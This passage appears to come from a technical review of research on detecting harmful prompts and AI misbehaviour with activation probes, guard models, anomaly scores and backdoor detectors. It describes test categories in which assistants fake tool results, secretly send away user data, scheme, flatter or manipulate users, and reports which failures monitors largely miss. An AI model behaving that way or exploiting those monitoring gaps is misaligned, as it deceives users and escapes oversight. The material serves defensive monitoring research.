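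The same two-way design can also improve training data. WildJailbreak, a dataset introduced in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), contains 262,000 pairs of prompts and responses, with four kinds of prompt:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | Requests that resemble harmful ones in form but have no harmful intent | Direct harmful requests |
| **Disguised** | Harmless requests in jailbreak-style wording | Harmful requests in jailbreak-style wording |

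Suppose a training set contains only 1,000 plain harmless prompts and 1,000 disguised harmful ones. A classifier that flags every disguised prompt gets all 2,000 right. If the developers add 1,000 plain harmful prompts and 1,000 disguised harmless ones, the same rule gets only 2,000 of the 4,000 right. To do better, the classifier has to use something other than disguise to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

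If the plain harmless prompts were all about recipes and travel, a classifier could learn to flag any mention of weapons or hacking. WildJailbreak makes this rule less useful because its plain harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones.

The researchers trained chatbots, rather than filters, on the data. They found that a chatbot needed all four kinds of prompt in its training to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Training on plain prompts improved behaviour on disguised prompts and vice versa, but a mixture worked best. The data are synthetic, however, so a model could still learn patterns of phrasing that are absent from real users' prompts.

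### Harmless prompts written like harmful ones

Researchers have trained many probes on much less carefully balanced data. Typically, the harmful prompts come from one collection and the harmless ones from another, so a probe might use any difference between the collections to tell the prompts apart.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, investigated which clues such probes use. They trained a classifier on activations from the last token of each prompt to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, accuracy was above 98%.

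The results were very different on collections that the probes had not been trained on. Wang and colleagues trained probes on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes correctly passed between 79% and 95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, but they caught at most 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench. One probe caught none of the HarmBench requests. Larger models did not consistently help. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught less than 1% of the requests in either HarmBench or AdvBench.

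The form of the prompts may explain part of this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mainly of instructions. A probe could separate the training data by classifying questions as harmful and instructions as harmless, but it would then miss most of AdvBench.

Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short phrases. Its accuracy on prompts from familiar collections ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. Probes on a model's first layer, where the model has done little processing, were 94% to 98% accurate. These results show that wording is enough to separate the collections, but they do not prove that the other probes relied on it.

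In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful parts of each prompt with harmless ones while preserving its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then asked GPT-4o to paraphrase these harmless rewrites so that they no longer followed the original phrasing. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless collection. In the last two columns, accuracy is the share of prompts that a probe correctly classified as harmless.

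| Model | Harmful collection | Original test | Harmless rewrites | Paraphrased rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

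The probes wrongly flagged between 63% and 79% of the harmless rewrites, but no more than about 17% of the paraphrases. If GPT-4o preserved the meaning, the two versions were equally harmless, so the difference must have come from the wording. The same kind of probe flagged more than 90% of rewrites of JailbreakBench prompts.

The probes also reacted to individual words. They wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes mainly learn the phrasing of instructions and "trigger words" instead of harm.

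The experiments show that wording had a large effect, but they do not rule out that the probes also responded to harm. A probe might score every harmful prompt above its harmless rewrite and still put both above the threshold. The AUROC for originals against rewrites could reveal that difference, but accuracy cannot. Wang and colleagues also did not report results for harmful prompts paraphrased in the same way as the harmless ones, so the comparison is incomplete. Some of the rewrites may have been odd, because GPT-4o was instructed to choose harmless words that sounded or looked like the harmful ones.

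In the training data for these probes, AdvBench's phrasing appeared only in harmful prompts. The probes could therefore classify prompts well by relying on that phrasing, but this stopped working when they were tested on the rewrites.

Wang and colleagues then asked the same three models directly whether prompts were safe. They were 96.5% to 100% accurate on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models had no training examples for this task, so they could not have learned which collection's phrasing went with which label. This result fits the success of general models in the benchmark by Mariaccia and colleagues. But the test did not include the harmless rewrites or XSTest, so it does not show whether the models would also have reacted to alarming words.

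### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied the same weakness with far more varied data. The benchmark has 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. The malicious prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and instructions hidden in emails or other documents. The harmless prompts include ordinary questions and business emails.

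The usual test, cross-validation, draws both training and test prompts from every dataset. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains a probe on all datasets but one, tests it on the missing one, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged two similar datasets, which left 17 rounds for each model. The table gives the AUROC for the combined results.

| Model | Usual cross-validation | Test dataset left out of training |
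|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With Llama, the probe ranked 0.4% of pairs wrongly in the usual test and 8.8% when its training data excluded the test dataset. Some of this increase may come from combining scores from 17 probes, since those scores may not be on the same scale.

Results varied widely between datasets. The Llama probe's accuracy on Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. On harmless emails from the energy company Enron, it fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, so the probe flagged about one email in six. On Safeguard, it fell by only 1.2 percentage points. The probe caught 90.8% of the direct requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench when it had not trained on them.

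Fomin attributes the gap partly to dataset shortcuts, which are clues that identify a prompt's source. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. If a probe can recognise an Enron email from its format, it can label the email harmless regardless of its content. A simple classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations 89% of the time.

To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. For each feature $j$, Fomin compared its weight in the full classifier, $w_j$, with its weight when dataset $i$ was missing, $w_j^{(-i)}$:

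$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

The result, called retention, is near 1 if a feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. If a feature's weight drops from 2 to 0.06 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 0.03, so nearly all of its apparent value depended on that dataset. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By that standard, 14 (28%) of the 50 most heavily weighted features in the Llama classifier were shortcuts. With stricter or looser cut-offs, the share ranged from 14% to 56%.

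Six of the 14 features were hard to recognise as shortcuts because they were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, as a useful sign of danger would be. But their weights collapsed when a particular dataset was missing.

Removing the 14 shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap. In a broader attempt, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted which dataset a prompt came from. This lowered average accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Information about a prompt's source evidently overlaps with information about its harmfulness. Five other techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their data sources did not close the gap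 either.

Leaving out a dataset changes the style of the training data and can also remove a type of attack that appears in no other dataset. The lower scores therefore combine the effects of unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar harm, which the rewriting experiment separates more clearly. The probes still did much better than guessing, and the Llama probe was 5.8 percentage points more accurate on unseen datasets than a baseline based on Mahalanobis distance.

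Detection rates varied widely with the type of classifier. Meta's Llama Guard caught 97.4% of the direct harmful requests while flagging 3.0% of harmless prompts. A Llama model that answered a question about each prompt caught 85.8% at a false positive rate of 4.4%, and Fomin's probe caught 64.7% at 3.7%. The probe did better than Llama Guard on instructions hidden in documents, catching 53.1% against 27.4%.

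In a follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. In leave-one-dataset-out tests, this raised the average AUROC by up to about 4 percentage points. On HarmBench, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

The instruction worked about as well with the labels "A" and "B" as with "malicious" and "benign". Adding an unrelated fact about the ocean did not help with Llama. Asking the model to classify seems to make its activations easier to separate, even when the categories have no stated meaning. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

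### Harmful intent across 12 models

Other results from 2026 are more favourable to trained probes. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested 12 small models from four families. Each family had a base version, one trained to follow instructions, and one that outside developers had altered so that it no longer refused requests.

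The simplest method used 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. It subtracted the average activations of the harmless prompts, $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$, from those of the harmful ones and scaled the result to length 1:

$$w = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\|\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}\|}$$

A new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along $w$. A second method adjusted this direction so that as many harmful examples as possible scored above the harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer then tested both methods on new prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca, and on three collections absent from training: HarmBench, JailbreakBench and the harmless questions in XSTest.

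Before training, Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation from every prompt. AdvBench requests always ended in a full stop, while only 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts ended in any punctuation. A classifier that used only the last character would have had an AUROC above 0.99 on those two collections. Researchers who missed this difference could have mistaken a classifier that recognised full stops for an excellent harm detector.

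The table compares the probes with four existing safety classifiers and with scores that used no labels. The probe results are averages over the 12 models.

| Filter | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Probe, adjusted direction | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Probe, difference of averages | 0.975 | 70.6% |
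| Latent Guard, another probe | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 0.939 | 30.4% |
| Scores without labels, including perplexity | below 0.78 | below 5% |

With 100 labelled examples of each kind, the better probe caught about four in five harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. The scores that used no labels, which included perplexity and the angle between a prompt's activations and the harmless average, caught fewer than one in twenty on every model, even though Llorente-Saguer gave them an advantage by reversing any score that ranked harmful prompts below harmless ones.

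The probes also ranked prompts from new collections well, with an average AUROC of 0.961 for HarmBench against Alpaca and 0.979 for HarmBench against XSTest. The XSTest result suggests that the probes were not simply reacting to alarming words. But XSTest consists largely of questions and the harmful collections mostly of commands, so the probes could still have used sentence form to help tell them apart.

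Probes on the model versions that no longer refused requests had AUROCs within 0.003 of those on the versions that still refused. The probes were therefore not just predicting whether a model was about to refuse. This agrees with the finding by Mariaccia and colleagues that models sometimes answer requests they can identify as harmful.

A probe may need retraining when the model changes. In the Gemma-3 family, Llorente-Saguer took a direction from the base model and applied it to the instruction-following version. At a strict threshold, recall was 17.5%, compared with 75.1% for a direction trained on the instruction-following version itself. AUROC fell by only 0.057, so the ranking remained fairly good.

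The direction also depended on how the researcher summarised the activations. Taking the highest value across all tokens and using only the last token gave directions about 73 degrees apart, although both separated the prompts well. The probe therefore found one useful way to distinguish the two groups, which may not be how the model represents harm. The tests covered only clean, single-message prompts in English, with no disguised requests.

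### Following the signal from layer to layer

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, looked at every layer of a model instead of one. Their classifier, HERALD, learns a separate harmful direction $v_l$ for each layer $l$ and measures how closely the last token's activations $h_l$ align with it:

$$p_l = \frac{h_l \cdot v_l}{\|h_l\|\,\|v_l\|}$$

This gives one number per layer, between −1 and 1. For harmful prompts the numbers tend to rise steadily through the model, while for harmless prompts they stay near zero or fluctuate. HERALD summarises the sequence with seven measures, such as its final value, how consistently it rises, and the first layer at which it passes a threshold. A very small neural network then classifies the prompt from those seven measures.

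Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on WildGuardMix, the dataset that accompanies WildGuard, and then measured its false positives on seven harmless benchmarks. Its average false positive rate was between 1.1% and 1.4%, depending on the underlying model. HERALD flagged no prompts in the code benchmark or the school mathematics benchmark.

Code and mathematics are among the texts most likely to set off a perplexity filter, so this result shows that a trained classifier can ignore unusual formats. It does not show that HERALD can recognize harmful requests that contain code, because a classifier that treated all code as harmless would have the same false positive rate. A fuller test would include such requests.

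HERALD also flagged everyday prompts at a higher rate than its average, between 2.9% and 6.1% of Alpaca's ordinary instructions. Its false alarms therefore fell mostly on ordinary requests, whereas an anomaly score would be expected to flag mostly unusual ones.

On eight benchmarks of harmful prompts, HERALD's average F1 score ranged from 84.7 to 89.3 across the four models, compared with 87.8 for Llama Guard 3. It was less reliable after training on a single source. When Mohammad and Bayazıt trained it only on the Aegis dataset, its F1 on HarmBench was 9 to 13 points lower than with WildGuardMix.

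The layer at which the signal appears is a clue to what the classifier detects. In a 32-layer Llama model, jailbreaks passed the threshold at about layer 7 on average, and direct harmful requests at about layer 14. Mohammad and Bayazıt believe that jailbreaks produce a steady rise because their intent emerges gradually. But early layers mostly represent the surface features of a text, so an early signal could also mean that HERALD recognises the style of jailbreaks. The later signal for direct requests is easier to explain as a response to meaning, since those requests have little distinctive style.

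The researchers also removed the harmful direction from the layer where the signal rose fastest, and Llama's refusal rate on a set of jailbreaks fell from 94.5% to 61%. Removing it from an early or late layer had much less effect. This suggests that the direction influences the model's behaviour, although removing a random direction from the same layer would have been a useful comparison.

Developers have also had good results with labelled data generated by a language model. In 2025, Anthropic reported that small classifiers built on a chatbot's activations were nearly as accurate as separate classifiers that required more computation. The best version slightly outperformed a separate classifier that increased computation by about 25%. The test prompts included some that outside testers had written to attack other classifiers, but the researchers recommended testing the new classifiers against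 people trying to defeat them specifically.

### Why similar probes gave such different results

The probes Wang and colleagues tested missed most of HarmBench, while those Llorente-Saguer tested separated it well from harmless prompts. Some of the difference comes from what they measured. A probe that gives every harmful prompt in a new dataset a score of 0.4 and every harmless one a score of 0.1 has an AUROC of 1, but it catches nothing at a threshold of 0.5. Wang and colleagues used the thresholds learned in training. Llorente-Saguer set the threshold using the 750 harmless prompts in the test, where a 1% false positive rate represents seven or eight prompts. In a working filter, the threshold has to be set before the new prompts arrive.

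Thresholds explain only part of the results. David and Fomin's basic test had an AUROC of 0.81 on HarmBench, which shows that ranking can suffer too. The studies also used different training prompts, layers and ways of summarising activations. Llorente-Saguer removed one obvious shortcut before training, but others may remain in any of these prompt collections.

Results varied widely among the existing safety classifiers in Llorente-Saguer's test, even though these were large models trained on labelled examples. At the same false positive rate of 1%, WildGuard caught 99.6% of the harmful prompts and ShieldGemma caught 30.4%. WildGuard's developers deliberately included plain and jailbreak-style wording in both their harmful and harmless examples, which may have helped, though the two systems differ in many other ways. Labels allow a classifier to learn the difference between harmful and harmless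 requests, but it may still fail to, especially when wording alone predicts the label in its training data.

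## Experiments that add an anomaly score to a harmfulness classifier

A harmfulness classifier can fail on new kinds of harm or unfamiliar wording, and researchers proposed anomaly scores for such cases. An obvious design combines the two, so that the classifier catches harms like those in its training data and the anomaly score catches some of the rest. This design is hard to test on ready-made guard models because their developers trained them on so many examples that outsiders can seldom tell whether a request the models miss is unlike their training data.

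Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by training their own guard models on deliberately limited data. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests those models on failures that the training data left out.

### Seven failures missing from the training data

The guard models learned from 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts came from Anthropic's hh-rlhf collection. A language model wrote the replies, with instructions to show a chosen level of harmful intent, and another model judged how harmful each conversation turned out to be. The test conversations contain seven other kinds of failure:

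| Failure | What happens | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | A disguised request gets a harmful answer | 583 |
| Missing tools | The assistant pretends that a failed or nonexistent tool worked | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool calls | The assistant secretly uses a tool, for example to send away the user's data | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | The assistant writes code with a security hole | 1,998 |
| Scheming | The assistant's written reasoning reveals a hidden harmful plan | 1,006 |
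| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 2,203 |
| Controlling | The assistant steers the user towards choices that hurt the user | 1,499 |

Only the jailbreak set depends on disguised harmful requests. In the other six sets, the problem is the assistant's behavior, often in response to an innocent question. The monitor also takes both the prompt and the reply as input. MOOD is therefore indirect evidence about prompt-only filters.

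Feng and colleagues checked whether the failures were new by having a language model search for them in samples of the training data. It flagged matches in 0.3% to 2.9% of the guard's training conversations for six of the failures, and in 7.8% for controlling replies. They attribute most of the matches to the language model's mistakes, but controlling replies may still be the least novel of the seven failures.

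Each monitor's threshold is set to give a 1% false positive rate on 2,160 familiar safe conversations, so the threshold used for all other conversations depends on about 22 of these.

### Adding the two scores

The combined monitor multiplies the anomaly score $a(x)$ by a weight $\lambda$ and adds the result to the guard model's harm score $g(x)$:

$$c(x) = g(x) + \lambda\, a(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is necessary because typical Mahalanobis distances in these experiments ran from 50 to 100, while the guard's scores were much smaller. Feng and colleagues chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar harmful conversations at the 1% threshold. They did not use any of the seven new failures to choose it, since that would have tuned the monitor on its test data.

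As an invented example, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1, the guard's threshold on its own is 2, and the threshold for the sum is 8. The sum's threshold is higher because the distance term adds to every conversation's score.

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Sum | Guard alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical safe chat | −3 | 60 | 3 | passes | passes |
| Harm of a familiar kind | 5 | 65 | 11.5 | flags | flags |
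| Jailbreak in an odd format | 0.5 | 90 | 9.5 | passes | flags |
| Direct harmful request that the guard underrates | 0.5 | 60 | 6.5 | passes | passes |
| Direct harmful request in very ordinary words | 2.5 | 52 | 7.7 | flags | passes |
| Harmless chat in Swahili | −3 | 140 | 11 | passes | flags |

The guard gives the jailbreak and the underrated direct request the same score, but only the jailbreak's distance is large enough to push it over the threshold. The other direct request is no longer flagged because its distance is below average. The rule for choosing $\lambda$ limits such losses only in total, so the monitor may miss some familiar harms that the guard alone would have caught, as long as it catches at least as many others.

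### What the anomaly score caught

The main results use guard models built from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. All figures are recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
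| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages include familiar harm as an eighth test set. Over the seven new failures alone, average recall rises from 31.3% to 38.1% with Mahalanobis distance and to 39.2% with both scores. Jailbreaks account for about 40% of that gain.

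Adding Mahalanobis distance raises recall on familiar harm by only half a percentage point, or about four of the 784 conversations. The rule for $\lambda$ keeps this figure from falling but allows it to rise. Familiar harm is the closest thing in MOOD to a plainly worded dangerous request, because it includes undisguised harmful questions from hh-rlhf. MOOD lacks a set of plain requests for a harm that is new to the guard, so it can't show how an anomaly score would treat them.

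The gain also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding Mahalanobis distance raised average recall by only 1.2 points, from 33.7% to 34.9%, and adding both scores raised it by 1.8. At 2%, adding Mahalanobis distance raised it by 12.2 points, from 44.1% to 56.3%. At 1%, the table with these figures differs slightly from the main table, giving 43.1% for Mahalanobis distance and 44.8% for both scores. Those are the main table's figures for perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, so someone may have copied them into the wrong rows.

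The two anomaly scores have different weaknesses. A sycophantic reply contains flattery throughout, so many of its words are surprising and the average perplexity rises. When an assistant lies about a failed tool, only a few words are surprising, and averaging over the conversation hides them.

For Mahalanobis distance, Feng and colleagues looked at the activations of a larger guard, built from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. Familiar conversations fell mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and harmful ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling replies fell along the same line, and adding distance improved their detection relatively little. The tool and code conversations lay further off the line and had the largest relative gains, but from a baseline near zero. Recall on insecure code, for example, rose from zero to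 only 3.2%.

Two other ways of measuring unfamiliarity did less well on Gemma 2 9B. The first took the highest score from five separately trained guards, in the hope that they would disagree about unfamiliar conversations. They mostly agreed, and average recall was 37.1%, slightly below that of a single guard. The second had a language model rate its own certainty about whether each conversation was acceptable. Adding this rating to the guard raised average recall to 41.2%, but lowered it by a point with the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

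### Labels improve the distance score

Feng and colleagues compared Mahalanobis scores computed from the activations of two models. One was Gemma as Google released it before any safety training, and the other was the guard model, which is the same Gemma after training on the labelled conversations. For each, they fitted the average and covariance to safe conversations only and added the resulting distance to the guard's score.

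| Source of activations | Jailbreaks caught | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| No anomaly score | 46.3% | 38.8% |
| Untuned model, last token | 50.0% | 39.4% |
| Untuned model, average over tokens | 53.0% | 39.3% |
| Guard model, average over tokens | 51.9% | 39.3% |
| Guard model, last token | 64.7% | 44.8% |

Distance adds 6 points to average recall when it is measured on the guard's last token, but only 0.6 points on the untuned model's. The guard makes its decision from the last token, so training on labels changes the activations there most directly, and averaging over all the tokens loses nearly the whole benefit. Most of the detector's value in this experiment therefore depends on labelled harmful conversations, even though it measures distance from safe ones, as a one-class method would.

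Anthropic's ten harmful examples in 2022 also helped, but they came from the same collection of harm as the test. The labels here concern other kinds of harm and still improve the distance score on jailbreaks. A plausible reason is that training on labels shrinks variation unrelated to safety, which reduces the kind of noise that swamped the signal in the 4,096-dimensional example.

There is also reason for caution, because training can leave out distinctions that the labels don't require, as Li and colleagues found with pictures of dogs. Some unforeseen harm may depend on one of those distinctions, which would fit the very low recall on insecure code and tool use.

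### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues ran the same monitors, with the same thresholds, on their 500 harmless Swahili conversations.

| Monitor | Average recall | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard with self-rated certainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Guard with perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
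| The same, after adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set | 44.8% | 7.6% |

A monitor that mistakenly flags 1% of English conversations therefore flags nearly every Swahili one. Correcting this with only 20 harmless examples removed more than 90% of the false alarms without reducing recall.

The formula for Mahalanobis distance explains how so few examples can do this. Suppose the Swahili conversations all lie in roughly the same direction from the average, at a distance $D$. Adding $m$ of them to a reference set of $n$ conversations stretches the measured spread in that direction, and the distance shrinks to

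$$D_{\text{new}}^2 \approx \frac{D^2}{1 + \frac{m}{n}D^2} < \frac{n}{m}$$

With invented values of $n = 50{,}000$, $m = 20$ and $D = 100$, the new distance is about 45. Those 20 examples would bring the Swahili conversations within 50 however far away they started. With a reference set of a million, the same 20 examples would reduce the distance only from 100 to about 91, so a developer with a large reference set would have to add more examples or give them extra weight.

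The stretching affects only the direction in which the new examples lie. A harmless conversation in Yoruba might benefit from the Swahili examples if the model represents the two languages similarly. An error log, a chess game in notation or a page of sheet music typed as text probably lies in another direction and would stay as far away as before. Each kind of harmless but unusual input needs its own batch of examples, and somebody has to notice the false alarms and confirm that the conversations are safe. This doesn't work for a format that one user invents and sends once, because there aren't enough examples to make a batch.

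The repair may also cause the monitor to miss some harmful conversations. It would reduce the distance of a harmful Swahili conversation as much as that of a harmless one, so the monitor would depend on the guard to catch it. The guard flagged none of the safe Swahili conversations, which could mean that it can distinguish safe from harmful conversations in Swahili or that it labels everything in Swahili safe. Testing it on harmful Swahili conversations would show which, but the benchmark's Swahili set contains only safe ones.

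### A larger guard or more varied training data

An operator could also improve monitoring by using a larger guard model. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both anomaly scores had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard with no anomaly score. Feng and colleagues present this as evidence that anomaly scores help more than a twentyfold increase in size.

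Other results make the comparison less clear. The small guard was better at detecting scheming even without anomaly scores, at 35.8% against 24.8%, so part of its advantage does not come from them. The large guard still caught more of the familiar harm (88.6% against 84.2%) and more controlling replies (86.3% against 74.2%). In the Gemma 2 family, the result was reversed. The smallest guard with both anomaly scores reached 34.8%, below the 40.4% of the largest guard alone. The largest Gemma models may have been at a disadvantage, since Feng and colleagues trained every size with the same settings and suspect that these did not suit the 27-billion-parameter version.

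Another option is to train the guard on more varied labeled data. For each of the seven failures, the researchers trained a guard on the original data plus examples of the other six, then tested it on the one left out. The table compares those guards with the anomaly score, again using Gemma 2 9B.

| Left-out failure | Original guard | Original guard with Mahalanobis distance | Guard trained on the other six failures |
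|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.5% |

The wider training set did better than the anomaly score on six of the seven failures, though only slightly on some. It averaged 51.8%, against 38.1% for the anomaly score. Some of this advantage comes from similarity between the failures, since training a guard on one kind of deception about tools helps it detect the other.

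Feng and colleagues tested whether variety helps beyond such resemblances. They trained separate guards, each with only one extra failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of those guards flagged it. If a guard learns something general from variety, one trained on all six extra failures should do better than the separate guards combined. It did for scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) and hidden tool calls (40.7% against 23.5%), but not for jailbreaks (61.2% against 68.6%), sycophancy or controlling replies. They conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone. That seems right, but the same figures suggest that a developer who can get thousands of new labelled examples should usually do so before adding a distance score. The natural next test would be a guard with both the wider training and an anomaly score.

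### A combined score with a guaranteed recall

MOOD fixes the false positive rate and measures recall. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) does the reverse for jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. It combines the output of an existing jailbreak classifier with an outlier score measured against harmless messages, and stops a conversation when the combined score crosses a threshold. It sets the threshold using known attacks. With 99 attacks and a target of 95%, for example, the threshold has to stop at least 95 of them in time. A theorem then guarantees that the system will stop a new attack in time with at least 95% probability.

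The guarantee holds whatever score the system uses, and a system that stopped every conversation would satisfy it. With a better score, the system interrupts fewer harmless conversations. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem report that adding the outlier score reduced these false refusals compared with the classifiers alone.

The theorem assumes that new attacks come from the same source as the known ones, in the sense that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. An unforeseen kind of attack breaks that assumption. The outlier score might still catch it, but the theorem's 95% guarantee no longer applies.

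### Models with a hidden quirk

Sometimes there are no labelled examples of a failure because nobody knows what it looks like. In 2022 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which means watching for answers that a model produces in an unusual way internally, even when the answers look fine.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on models trained to answer differently depending on the name in a question. The models should answer correctly if the question mentions a character with one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and follow a rule of thumb that is only sometimes right if it mentions one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The researchers trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then checked whether they could separate Alice from Bob on hard questions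 with names not used in that training.

The extra names matter because a detector could get a perfect score on the earlier version, which had only one Alice and one Bob, from the name alone. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind these experiments, had reported an average AUROC of 0.95 on that version. With varied names, the group's best detector that used only trusted examples reached 0.87 on the model Mistral 7B.

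Johnston and colleagues report an average of 0.82 for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores varied widely between subjects. On Llama, the average over all detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for each kind of arithmetic, but between 0.42 and 0.53 for every other subject, which is about as good as guessing. Llama had never properly learned the quirk for some of those subjects, so there was little to detect. But it had learned the quirk for questions about city populations and for judging a text's sentiment, and the detectors still averaged only 0.49 and 0.53 on these. On Mistral, the population questions gave 0.91.

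Changing the detector rarely helped. Across subjects and layers, the results of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of a nearest-neighbour method and at 0.99 with those of a sparse-autoencoder method. A probe trained on labelled misconceptions, a loosely related fault, reached an AUROC of only 0.64 on Mistral, so those labels could not replace labels for the fault being detected. In preliminary trials, the kind of adjusted Mahalanobis distance that worked best for Anthropic in 2022 did worse than the plain version.

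Detection worked about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would differ. For Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROCs were 0.83 when they would agree and 0.79 when they would differ. The detectors were therefore detecting a change in how the model answered, whether or not it led to a mistake. This is the goal of mechanistic anomaly detection, but an operator who wants to stop bad answers would still have to check which flagged answers are bad.

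### Layer-by-layer fingerprints

A backdoor is a more dangerous kind of hidden habit. Someone trains a model to misbehave when a certain word, phrase or style appears in the prompt and to act normally otherwise. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, look for the moment when the model changes course. They take the last token's activations $h_\ell$ at each layer, subtract them from those at the next layer, and measure how unusual the change is:

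$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell, \qquad s_\ell = \left\| \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\|$$

The averages $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviations $\sigma_\ell$ come from 200 harmless examples. Each layer yields one number, and a second Mahalanobis distance combines these numbers into a single score. A model with 32 layers needs a covariance matrix for only 32 numbers rather than thousands, so 200 examples are enough. The target false positive rate for the threshold is 10%.

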